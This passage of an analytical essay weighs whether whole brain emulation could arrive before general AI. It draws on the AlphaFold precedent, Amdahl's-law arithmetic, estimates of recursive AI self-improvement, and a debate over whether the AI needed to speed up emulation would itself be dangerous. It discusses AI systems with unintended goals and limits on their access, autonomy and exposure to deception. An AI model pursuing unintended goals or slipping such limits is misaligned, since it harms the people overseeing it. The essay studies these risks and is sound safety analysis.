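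Activity prediction now has benchmarks such as ZAPBench, but they are very new, while CASP had been running for 26 years when AlphaFold 2 won. A good score on these benchmarks is also weaker evidence that a model is right, because a brain model can predict activity well with the wrong connections, whereas a protein model can't score 90 at CASP with the wrong shape. A contest modelled on CASP could test whether models predict the effects of silencing neurons, as Jain and Lichtman also suggest. Laboratories would keep the results secret until the teams had submitted their predictions.

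Update rules are furthest from meeting the conditions. Researchers have not agreed on which properties of a neuron a model should predict, over what period, or how much error is acceptable. Mohnen and Gans describe a similar difficulty in protein science, where how proteins move and join together has never had as clean a computational definition as folding.

The missing data would cost a similar amount to the data behind AlphaFold. The largest campaign in the 2026 memo on brain emulation, with 100 million measurements, would cost $5–10 billion, which is about the low end of the estimate for the Protein Data Bank. But collecting data on purpose can be slow and wasteful. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, published structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected. A more recent British project, OpenBind, aims to determine 500,000 structures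 of proteins attached to small molecules in five years. If it succeeds and binding predictions then improve, that would be good evidence that funding can create the conditions that already existed for AlphaFold.

AlphaFold offers much less help with scanning. AlphaFold can often replace an experiment because DNA, which is cheap to sequence, determines a protein's structure, which is expensive to measure. But no cheap measurement determines the structure of an individual's brain. Identical twins have almost the same DNA but different memories, so a team that wants to copy a particular person has to scan that person's brain.

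### What AlphaFold changed in laboratories

DeepMind released the first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein counted the experimentally determined structures that laboratories deposited up to early 2024 and found that the rate of deposits had hardly changed.

Part of the reason is that a prediction can't fully replace an experiment. Hill and Stein cite an analysis of about 100 proteins which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids with AlphaFold's highest confidence scores were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to show a protein in its default shape, while a biologist may need its shape with a drug attached. Some scientists may also have carried on simply because they are trained to determine structures.

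Laboratories have instead used AlphaFold to make their experiments easier. Most experimenters fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the pattern the rays make. This is easier if they can start from a similar structure. Before AlphaFold, that structure had to come from an earlier experiment. By early 2024, more than half of the researchers who used this method on a protein with no close relative of known structure started from an AlphaFold prediction.

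Other studies report larger effects on output. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Laboratories published 5.1% more papers. These are associations, and Hill and Stein cite separate evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

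Mohnen and Gans compared proteins instead of researchers. They estimate that AlphaFold raised the number of experimental structures by 41% for proteins it could predict confidently from end to end. The increase came from further work on proteins that biologists had already studied, and the number of proteins getting their first experimental structure did not rise. These results don't necessarily contradict the flat total, because the studies compare some proteins or researchers with others, and gains in one group can come with losses elsewhere.

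It is less clear whether AlphaFold has encouraged researchers to explore unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans found fewer structures with entirely new folds, and warn that this could narrow the training data for future AI systems. But Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also associate the tool with more unusual structures. This matters for an emulation project because tools that work best on well-studied brain regions could draw researchers away from the regions that a whole-brain model still lacks.

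The clearest benefit was in basic biology. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Research on the first group rose by 16–25% relative to the second, and the increase reached 35–40% by 2024. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, was studying how zebrafish sperm and eggs recognise each other. AlphaFold's predictions led the team to suspect that three sperm proteins act together, and further experiments confirmed it.

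The benefit had not reached drug development by 2024. Hill and Stein found no increase in early laboratory tests of possible drugs against proteins with newly predicted structures. Their estimate is imprecise and excludes companies' unpublished work. Google DeepMind (2025) describes Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company founded in 2021, as one of AlphaFold's most exciting results, but public data would not show most of what such a company does.

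Still, the delay has a plausible explanation. Before testing drugs against a protein, researchers need good evidence of what it does and how it contributes to a disease. A structure supplies only part of that evidence. Developing a drug takes years even when the target has been thoroughly studied. Biologists published the structure of an important HIV enzyme in 1989, and American regulators approved the first drug to block it in 1995, after an unusually fast review. An instant prediction of the structure could have saved time before 1989 but would have done little to shorten the six years that followed.

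AlphaFold therefore solved a prediction problem without speeding up the rest of biology nearly as much. Emulation could follow the same pattern if cheap wiring maps arrive long before reliable update rules.

### What the precedent means for safety

On a hopeful reading, AlphaFold shows that narrow tools can produce huge scientific gains without dangerous abilities. It outperformed every other method at the famous problem of predicting protein structure, but it outputs only coordinates and confidence scores. People could still misuse such a tool, and DeepMind left viral proteins out of its public database for safety reasons. But deciding what to publish is a much more familiar problem than controlling a system that makes its own plans. Programs that trace neurons or identify neurotransmitters are also narrow tools that don't make their own plans.

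A more sceptical reading is that AlphaFold could be narrow because people had already done the work that required broader intelligence. They had defined the problem, agreed on a score and spent decades collecting the data. DeepMind's researchers also built knowledge of geometry and evolution into the network. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude only that AI can enable progress when applied to a clearly defined bottleneck with existing data. Much of the work on emulation hasn't reached that point. Someone still has to work out what a model is missing, which is the step in davidad's plan that worried Sandberg. An AI that could do this would be much more like a general researcher than like AlphaFold.

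The sceptical reading fits most of emulation better, but narrow tools could still make the predictions, without general AI, if people defined the problems and paid for the data. That would keep the safety advantage but take longer. The Protein Data Bank had been growing for about 46 years when DeepMind took AlphaFold's training data from it. To help emulation arrive before general AI, automated laboratories would have to collect data on neurons far faster than that.

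## Whether AI tools speed up AI research more than neuroscience

AlphaFold helps only biologists, but language models that write code and analyse data help almost every field, including AI research. If these models speed up AI research more than neuroscience, they make emulation even less likely to arrive before general AI, although they speed up neuroscience too.

Suppose that at today's pace emulation needs E more years of work and general AI needs G. If AI tools make neuroscience a times faster and AI research b times faster, emulation comes first only if:

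E / a < G / b, which is the same as a / b > E / G

The Allen Institute expects human emulation in a few decades, and the 2026 memo on brain emulation puts general AI five to ten years away. With rough values of 30 years for emulation and 7.5 years for general AI, E / G is 4. If AI tools doubled the speed of both fields, emulation would take 15 years and general AI just under four, so general AI would still come first. To reverse the order, the tools would have to speed up neuroscience more than four times as much as AI research.

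### The arithmetic of partial automation

Making one part of a job faster leaves the rest taking as long as before. Let p be the share of a field's working time that goes to tasks AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster AI makes them. Work that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so the whole field speeds up by:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from within the company, where Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

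The table shows S for three values of p. They are invented for illustration, because nobody knows the true value for either field.

| Share of the work AI can speed up (p) | Tasks 5 times faster | Tasks 50 times faster | Tasks instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 34 | 100 |

If p were 0.9 for AI research and 0.4 for neuroscience, tools that made tasks 50 times faster would speed up AI research 8.5 times and neuroscience 1.6 times. General AI would then arrive in about 11 months and emulation in about 18 years.

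Better tools would also make the imbalance worse. When s rises from 5 to 50, the speed-up more than doubles in AI research but barely changes in neuroscience. In this example, a neuroscientist would gain much more from automating another tenth of the work than from a far better model for the tasks AI already does.

The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that tasks happen one after another and that the amount of work stays the same. An AI that chose better experiments could reduce the number a field needs, which would shorten even the slow part.

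### What determines how much AI can speed up

The most obvious difference between the two fields is how long experiments take. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, while a small AI experiment can finish in minutes. But AI researchers have to wait too, because large experiments need a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If researchers have more ideas than processors to test them on, faster coding won't help much. AI companies can reduce some of this delay by buying more chips, and the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Neuroscientists still have to wait for neurons, which grow no faster than they did a decade ago.

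Tasks are also easier to automate when their results are easy to check. An AI can try thousands of changes to a program if a test immediately shows whether each one worked. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making existing models run efficiently than with designing new kinds of model, which researchers can judge only after expensive training runs. In emulation, too, some results are easier to check than others. Proofreaders can check a traced neuron against the image, but a team might not discover that it failed to stain for an important receptor until it had scanned the brain and run the emulation.

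Physical work lowers p for neuroscience more than anything else. People or machines have to cut, stain and swell the tissue, and build the microscopes. AI research also depends on construction, but mostly of data centres, which other companies know how to build in large numbers. Even so, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

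Money affects how quickly a field can get through the tasks AI can't do, but not which tasks those are. AI companies can sell a better model and spend the revenue on more chips and researchers. A published brain map brings in no such revenue. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that companies are unlikely to pay for one because everybody would share the benefits.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

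Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily more progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

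In a more controlled test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster. By April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But 52 isn't a good estimate of s for AI research, because Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't translate into faster training of real models. The test is good evidence that Claude is now better than people at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

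Claude is less reliable at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

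Some research projects now need little human help. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

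*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test without an automatic score. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the work and found no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach unlike their own. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that Claude is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them.

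### Whether AI progress is feeding on itself

The formula for S treats s as fixed, but AI research can produce better AI, which then speeds up AI research again. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. Their condition is:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much more efficient AI algorithms become when research effort increases. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing to reach the same capability. The second term, e, is how much research effort increases when AI becomes slightly more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

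They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that r is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, and that c is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself only if e is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make research at least about 15% more productive.

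To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made researchers more than nine times as productive. The team concludes that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but thinks it is getting stronger.

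This is only mildly reassuring for supporters of emulation. AI research doesn't need to keep accelerating to beat neuroscience, and even a constant fourfold speed-up would bring general AI much closer. It helps their case more that research progress depends on computing as well as staff output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes to progress in proportion to its cost, four times as much labour would multiply research effort by only the cube root of four, or about 1.6.

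Faster AI research also might not bring general AI forward by as much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the "broad" abilities that most other work requires. AI could become extremely good at mathematics and at optimising its own code while improving slowly in messier areas. Progress could come in short spurts. If a model relies on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the computing, which limits further gains (Amdahl's law). But Cunningham and colleagues warn that a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly make AI useful for much more.

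A narrow acceleration would do little directly for neuroscience, which is one of the messier areas. It would give emulation researchers better software for tracing neurons and fitting models, but little help in working out what an emulation is missing.

### Evidence from neuroscience

Mapping the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* has become about forty times faster. Jain and Lichtman note that the first map took a decade, whereas in 2021 researchers completed eight maps in two years, or one every three months. Much of this gain came from machines that cut and photograph the tissue automatically, rather than from AI. The speed-up also took about forty years, which works out to an average improvement of roughly 10% a year.

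The worm also shows that faster mapping can do little for emulation, since researchers have had its wiring map for decades and still can't fully emulate it. Jain and Lichtman write that biologists hoped to combine the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour into one account of how the animal works, but have not managed to. If mapping is only a small part of the work of emulating a worm, making it 40 times faster barely reduces the total.

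AlphaFold is better evidence of how AI affects a whole field's output, though it comes from a different science. Researchers who built on it submitted many more experimental structures but published hardly any more papers. If AI affects neuroscience in the same way, neuroscientists will produce much more data without understanding the brain much sooner. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because AlphaFold does one job, while a language model can help with programming, statistics and reading the literature. But those tasks are also a large part of AI research, so language models could speed up that work as well.

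Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code and the fortyfold gain in worm mapping speed each describe a single task, and neither is good evidence about its whole field. The 52-fold figure compares Claude's code with the code it started from, while the worm figure compares mapping speeds about forty years apart. The comparable change for Claude is the rise in its speed-up from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in a year, a roughly 17-fold improvement. Many of the figures on AI research come from a company's own staff and models and measure how much code or other work people produce, whereas the neuroscience figures measure finished maps or publications.

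Faster progress in either field isn't necessarily due to AI tools, because both have also received more money and people. Cunningham and colleagues report that the staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year.

A fairer comparison would randomly assign teams in each field to work with or without AI tools. The AI research teams might have to reach a set score using a fixed amount of computing, and the neuroscience teams might have to predict what happens when someone silences particular neurons in a living fish. The ratio between the two speed-ups would directly estimate a / b, at least for those tasks. The estimate would probably overstate the speed-up in neuroscience if the fish recordings already existed, because AI helps least with collecting them.

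### What directed funding could change

Funders can speed up the physical part of neuroscience by paying for more equipment. If extra equipment makes that part m times faster, the formula becomes:

S = 1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/s)

In the earlier example, with p at 0.4 and s at 50, neuroscience would match the 8.5-fold speed-up in AI research if m were about 5.5. For neuroscience to speed up four times as much, m would have to be about 28.

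The 2026 memo puts spending specifically on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so 28 times as much would still be less than $1 billion. It puts spending on AI research at $100–200 billion a year. Emulation research could grow 28-fold much more easily than AI research because it is so much smaller.

Some delays, such as waiting for neurons to mature, are a harder problem because buying more equipment doesn't shorten them. A team also has to learn from its first emulations before it can improve the next ones. If half of the physical part had to happen in sequence, an m of 5.5 would give a speed-up of only 2.8, and no amount of money could raise it above about 3.2. Funding would help most with imaging, which many microscopes can do at once, and least with finding update rules that take weeks to act.

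Marblestone and Payne have proposed a project that money can speed up. They want the American government to spend $150 million over five years on mapping the brains of five small mammals. The work would go to a focused research organisation, a non-profit start-up with a full-time team, a fixed goal and an end date. About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million would cover running costs. They argue that university laboratories can't assign dozens of engineers to a single five-year goal because of how academic careers and grants work.

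Their schedule is very ambitious. The organisation would map ten cubic millimetres of brain in its first year and a whole male mouse brain by the end of its second, although the largest dense map of mammalian brain tissue so far covers about one cubic millimetre. They expect a connectome to cost about $30 million in the near future, though even a cost of $100 million would require nearly everything to go right. They also have a stake in the idea, since Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which pioneered this kind of organisation, and Payne runs E11 Bio. But even if the project took twice as long and cost several times as much, it would be a large advance for emulation, and governments often spend that much on scientific equipment.

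AI companies could also change the ratio by slowing down. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause its work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A slowdown would give neuroscience more time, even if AI tools helped it little.

### Brain research that helps AI

A large emulation programme could also bring general AI forward by revealing brain mechanisms that engineers could copy.

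Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that brain mapping is mostly safe in this respect. In his view, some parts of the brain, especially the cortex, run general learning algorithms. Others, especially the hypothalamus and the brainstem, produce the drives and rewards that determine what a person wants to learn and do. He hopes scientists will understand the parts that produce drives and rewards first. If they understood the cortex first, engineers could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to give it anything like compassion.

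Byrnes thinks scientists would learn more about the drives than about the cortex from cheaper wiring maps. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has already learned, much as a neural network's final weights show only indirectly how it was trained. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex intensively and already know a lot about its general layout. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which underlie the drives, contain hundreds of specialised circuits that few people have tried to map, apart from the circuits involved in common health problems such as obesity.

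Marblestone and Payne want to use their five brain maps in almost exactly this way. They chose a male mouse, a female mouse, the prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), the territorial tree shrew, and the naked mole-rat (which lives in cooperative colonies). Comparing the animals' reward circuits might show which circuits make some mammals more cooperative, and AI developers could try to build similar motives into their systems.

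However, wiring alone may be a poor guide to these circuits, because the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, which a wiring map doesn't show. Byrnes says that measuring neuropeptides and their receptors would make the maps more useful. He also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, which makes mole-rats a doubtful model for human values. The maps could also advance AI capabilities. Marblestone and Payne list energy-saving, brain-inspired computer chips among the expected benefits.

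The essay that calls emulation research net harmful predicts the opposite. It argues that researchers will learn to emulate parts of the brain long before the whole, because some parts are far harder to measure or model than others. Anyone who can copy a whole brain must already be able to copy a small piece of cortex. AI companies are very good at finding uses for such pieces, so a project that stopped halfway would give them new abilities without producing a trustworthy human mind. The essay also argues that a project probably couldn't keep its results secret until it reached full emulation, and notes that a company called Flourish already has $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm.

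The same essay warns that when machine learning is used to fill gaps in a brain model, training can find something that makes the model work better without finding what the human brain does. The result might behave like a person for half a minute and then drift away from human behavior as its artificial learning rules took effect. Each gap filled this way would make the model more capable but weaken the reason for trusting it, which was that it copied a human.

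Byrnes disagrees with the essay less than it seems. He also thinks that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could probably build a brain-like AI first. The essay grants that mapping might do more good than harm if researchers don't use it to work out the brain's learning algorithm. The main disagreement is over how much a mapping project would lead to work on that algorithm.

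### The estimate of one day

The 2026 memo's estimate that $100 million spent on emulation would bring general AI forward by about a day is the product of two rough guesses. The first is neuroscience's contribution to AI progress, which the memo puts at 3%, with a range of 1% to 10%. The second is the share of relevant neuroscience that $100 million would pay for. Taking annual spending of $1–2 billion, the memo puts this at 7%:

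0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The pessimistic values give about four days and the optimistic ones about five hours.

The 3% rests partly on a list of 20 major advances in AI. The memo counts only two as drawing heavily on neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network and the 1989 convolutional networks for processing images. Another five have weaker links to neuroscience, and the other 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo also supposes a 20% chance each decade that an unexpected discovery in neuroscience speeds up AI by five years. On average, that would raise neuroscience's contribution to 10%, which is already the top of the memo's range.

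The estimate suggests that a useful emulation project of this size would do more good than harm. If $100 million brought emulation forward by even a month, the gap between emulation and general AI would narrow by about 29 days. The history is reasonably good evidence that ordinary neuroscience won't suddenly transform AI.

But the critics are worried about something that hasn't happened yet. The essay accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI because, it says, brain emulation hasn't got far. If so, past averages would underestimate the risk from a project that succeeded. The method also assumes that every dollar spent on neuroscience is equally likely to help AI, although a project to discover how neurons learn is surely more likely to do so than one that maps the hypothalamus. And a $10 billion crash programme would cost at least five times the memo's figure for a year of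 relevant neuroscience, so it could change what the field discovers.

Funders could reduce the risk by choosing projects based on the kind of knowledge they produce. Eth observes that brain-inspired AI needs a conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation needs more detail. He recommends speeding up emulation only with technologies that help it much more than they help brain-inspired AI. He chose tiny probes that could record activity inside living neurons, but these probes could also reveal how neurons learn. Wiring maps fit his rule better because they provide a huge amount of detail and, if Byrnes is right, little insight into learning.

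Research on update rules, which govern how neurons learn, is the riskiest part of a brain emulation project because it would also help people build a brain-like AI. A project could avoid this research by building only frozen emulations, which can't learn. But the critical essay's author expects such an emulation to be like a person who can think for only a minute, and about as useful as a current language model. To produce emulated researchers, the project would have to study update rules.

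## Whether AI able to bring emulation forward by decades would already be dangerous

Even if brain research taught engineers nothing about building AI, the AI that speeds up this research could itself be dangerous. Supporters of emulation want tools strong enough to save decades of work. Critics think any AI that strong would be the very thing emulation was supposed to come before. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

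1. Bringing human emulation forward by decades requires AI that can do open-ended research and engineering, where nobody has defined the problem in advance or agreed how to score an answer.
2. AI that can do this can also improve AI, and can cause great harm if people misuse it or if it has goals that its makers didn't intend.
3. The plan therefore needs the kind of AI that its supporters wanted emulation to precede.

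If both premises are true, any AI tool strong enough to bring emulation forward by decades is already dangerous. A project that builds such a tool creates that danger. Renting the tool from a company that would have built it anyway adds little danger, but by then it is too late to achieve emulation before dangerous AI exists.

### Who has made the argument

A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* thought that nobody would be running good emulations by 2040 without help from "AI entities powerful enough to render the whole strategy moot". Even if the necessary computing power and knowledge of the brain existed by then, the commenter argued, something else would probably have used them to overtake the emulations. The argument depends mostly on which parts of the work need such powerful AI, and the commenter didn't explain that.

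Bostrom's better-known argument is about the brain research, and would apply even if people did all of it without AI. He predicted in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014) that work on emulation would probably lead first to neuromorphic AI, then to a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and later to a faithful copy of a person. Eth adds that neuromorphic AI would be messier than AI built from the ground up.

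*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the conditions that make promoting emulation a better idea. They include pessimism about people's ability to control engineered AI and an expectation that emulation and engineered AI will arrive at about the same time. If AI tools have to be good general researchers to speed up emulation, they also bring engineered AI forward, so they may not narrow the gap between the two arrival dates.

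*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a similar dilemma about a project's results, since any partial emulation good enough to be real progress would also help AI companies. According to the essay, AI safety research has followed the same pattern. Researchers who avoided studying how advanced AI would work never found a way to make it safe, while those who did study it mostly helped others to build it. An emulation project that relied on powerful AI would have dangerous tools as well as dangerous results.

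*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a 2013 paper, concludes that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research leading to emulation is completed. It suggests that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual, and perhaps also if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them. Neuron-tracing software fits this advice because it speeds up mapping much more than theory, whereas an AI that worked out how the brain learns would mainly speed up theory.

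### How many years the tools have to save

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that a workshop rated emulation as potentially the most impactful neuroscience approach to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible. How much AI help emulation needs depends on how much sooner it has to arrive.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes Schons's guess that the first human emulation could exist by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He assumed that researchers would first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, and warned that a human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo's forecast for general AI works out to around 2031 to 2036. If "late 2040s" means 2048, emulation would have to come 12 to 17 years sooner to arrive at the same time as general AI. With Schons's extra 20 to 50 years, it would have to come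 32 to 67 years sooner.

Emulation would also be too late if it arrived at the same time as general AI, because emulated researchers would need time to achieve anything. The memo's author thinks Schons had in mind a frozen emulation of a generic brain, so an emulation that could learn would take longer.

Narrow tools could plausibly save a few years, but that would make a difference only if general AI were much further away than the memo's author expects. The dilemma is about tools that would save a decade or more.

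The target looks less daunting as a speed-up. Starting from 2026, a project would have to do 22 years of work in ten years, which is 2.2 times faster, or in five years, which is 4.4 times faster. If AI makes some tasks instant and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives the share of working time that those tasks must take up:

p = 1 − 1/S

Here S is the speed-up for the whole project, and p is the share of the work that AI makes instant. For S = 2.2, p is about 55%, and for S = 4.4 it is about 77%. If AI made the tasks ten times faster instead of instant, the shares would be about 61% and 86%. The tools wouldn't have to automate everything, but they would have to speed up most of the work greatly.

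More funding could provide some of the speed-up without more capable AI. The memo accepts that spending on the scale of today's AI investment would bring emulation forward meaningfully, although its author doubts that anyone will spend that much before general AI arrives. The claim that only research-level AI could save decades is therefore too strong, though it is a fair guess for a project with realistic funding.

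### What each task demands of an AI

Davidad ranked the stages of emulation by how soon AI could speed them up. Ranking them by how general an AI would have to be to do the work gives a similar order, but shows more clearly where the danger begins.

| Task | What it demands | Least general AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons and labelling synapses | recognising patterns that people have already labelled | a narrow network |
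| Predicting how molecules and cells behave | fitting a fast model to simulations or measurements | several narrow networks |
| Choosing the next experiment | comparing rules that people have already written down | an optimisation program |
| Writing analysis and control software | general programming | a language model |
| Building and repairing thousands of microscopes | engineering in several fields, and robots | something close to superhuman AI |
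| Finding out what a failed emulation lacks | open-ended research | an AI as good as a human scientist |

Narrow tools can save a lot of time where the slow step is collecting or sorting data. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes writes that the circuits behind innate drives include a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. He wants mass-produced wiring maps so that researchers can work out which groups to study first. Software that can only trace neurons could therefore save far more than a few decades in this one area. But Byrnes adds that a map alone won't show which cells produce compassion, so somebody would still need a theory of what to look for.

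Building microscopes would demand a lot of an AI, but people already know how to do it. The memo calls it a modest industrial undertaking. It estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would need 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak, including those who process the tissue, which is about as many as one large factory employs. Schons's essay for Asimov Press also calls for a concerted effort to industrialise neuroscience, much of which is done in separate university laboratories. A project could hire these workers, so it would not need an AI that runs a fleet of robots.

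Programming is harder to classify. An emulation project needs a lot of software, and a language model that writes it well can probably also find weaknesses in other people's software. But such models already exist, so a laboratory that uses one doesn't create a new danger.

The remaining task is to find out why an emulation is wrong. Sandberg wanted the data to identify one explanation, not just one set of numbers that fits, and he wrote in 2023 that AI agents short of general AI hadn't yet proved useful for this. In the 2026 test, agents made no substantial progress on the questions of two unpublished AI papers, which suggests that the problem remains, although the test involved a different field.

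Nobody knows how much of the remaining work is of this kind. If it takes up more than about 45% of the time and AI can't speed it up, emulation can't arrive by 2036 on Schons's schedule, however good the other tools are. The share seems large, since a complete wiring map of the worm hasn't been enough to emulate it. For this reason, the first premise is probably true of human emulation, though false of brain mapping.

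Emulation research might also speed itself up. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that coarse brain simulations could help people build finer ones, so progress could be faster than expected. However, a simulation good enough to help with research would be the kind of partial emulation that critics fear.

### Ability, access and autonomy

An AI that could work out why an emulation fails could probably also work out why an AI model fails. In both cases it would have to explain the unexpected behaviour of a complicated network, test the explanation and decide what to measure next. The AI model would be easier to study, because experiments on it can take minutes instead of months. It is hard to see how anyone could build a system that did this work well on emulations but badly on AI models.

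Some of the biology could also be misused. E11 Bio, for example, uses viruses to carry its protein tags into neurons. An AI that could design much better viruses for this purpose might also be useful to a malicious person.

The danger also depends on what people let the AI do. This includes its access, such as whether it can reach the internet, laboratory robots or its own code, and its autonomy, meaning how much it does before a person checks. A model that answers written questions on an isolated computer can do much less harm than the same model controlling thousands of microscopes.

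Unfortunately, access and autonomy also speed up an AI's work, because an assistant that can't use the robots has to wait for someone who can. The second premise therefore describes well what such an AI could do, but whether it did any harm would depend partly on how much speed its owners were willing to give up by limiting its access and autonomy.

### Many narrow tools under human direction

One way to avoid the dilemma is to never build a general AI researcher. People would do the open-ended thinking and use separate systems to trace neurons, predict molecules and plan experiments. A participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* wondered whether AI that designs experiments and equipment could fit into something like Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model of AI development in which many separate systems each do a limited job and no single agent pursues goals across all of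 them.

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* describes an extreme version, inspired partly by AlphaFold. Researchers would simulate the chemistry of proteins, adjust the simulation until it matched measurements, and train a fast network to imitate it. They would use the protein models to build models of the working parts of a cell, and then of whole cells. Finally, they would simulate a brain growing from an embryo. The plan needs no whole-brain scan, so the result would be a new person rather than a copy of a trusted one. A model of how neurons grow and change would also include the update rules that a brain scan leaves out.

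The author, who admits to having no expertise, doesn't expect AI tools to bring about brain emulation before superhuman AI arrives unless work on superhuman AI stops for a long time. A commenter objected that a general AI pause would also stop the development of AlphaFold's successors. The author replied that most people who propose a pause want it to cover only general-purpose language models above a certain level of ability. Such a pause would let work on narrow tools continue, but people's safety would then depend mostly on the pause. Without one, the tools would still have to bring about emulation before general AI arrives.

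They would probably lose that race, because people would have to fit the tools together at human speed. In the passage the memo quotes, Schons expects AI to provide extraordinary acceleration in some places but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. If a hypothetical plan had 24 such steps, each with a 95% chance of working on schedule, the chance of all of them doing so would be only 29%.

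It is also doubtful whether people could copy a brain with narrow tools while learning little about how it works. The essay's author thinks a "copy only" project, which avoids extracting any of the brain's principles, would fail because the team would need partial models and small test emulations, and would have to fill gaps with machine learning. Byrnes, who disagrees with the author about wiring maps, also considers emulation without understanding impractical. He compares it to simulating a chip's individual transistors, which he says would be too slow to run even the 1972 game Pong in real time on today's fastest computer. The memo is more optimistic about computing. But if Byrnes is right, narrow tools wouldn't remove the risk that brain research helps people build AI.

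Still, this is the safest of the three replies. If the project fails, nobody has created an agent that they can't control.

### A capable assistant with limited access

Another option is to use a general researcher but restrict it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes "STEM AI", a system trained purely on science and engineering problems. Such a system might learn much less about persuading or deceiving people than a model trained on most of the internet. This approach is awkward for emulation, though, because an AI that had to predict how a person's brain responds to the world could hardly avoid learning about people.

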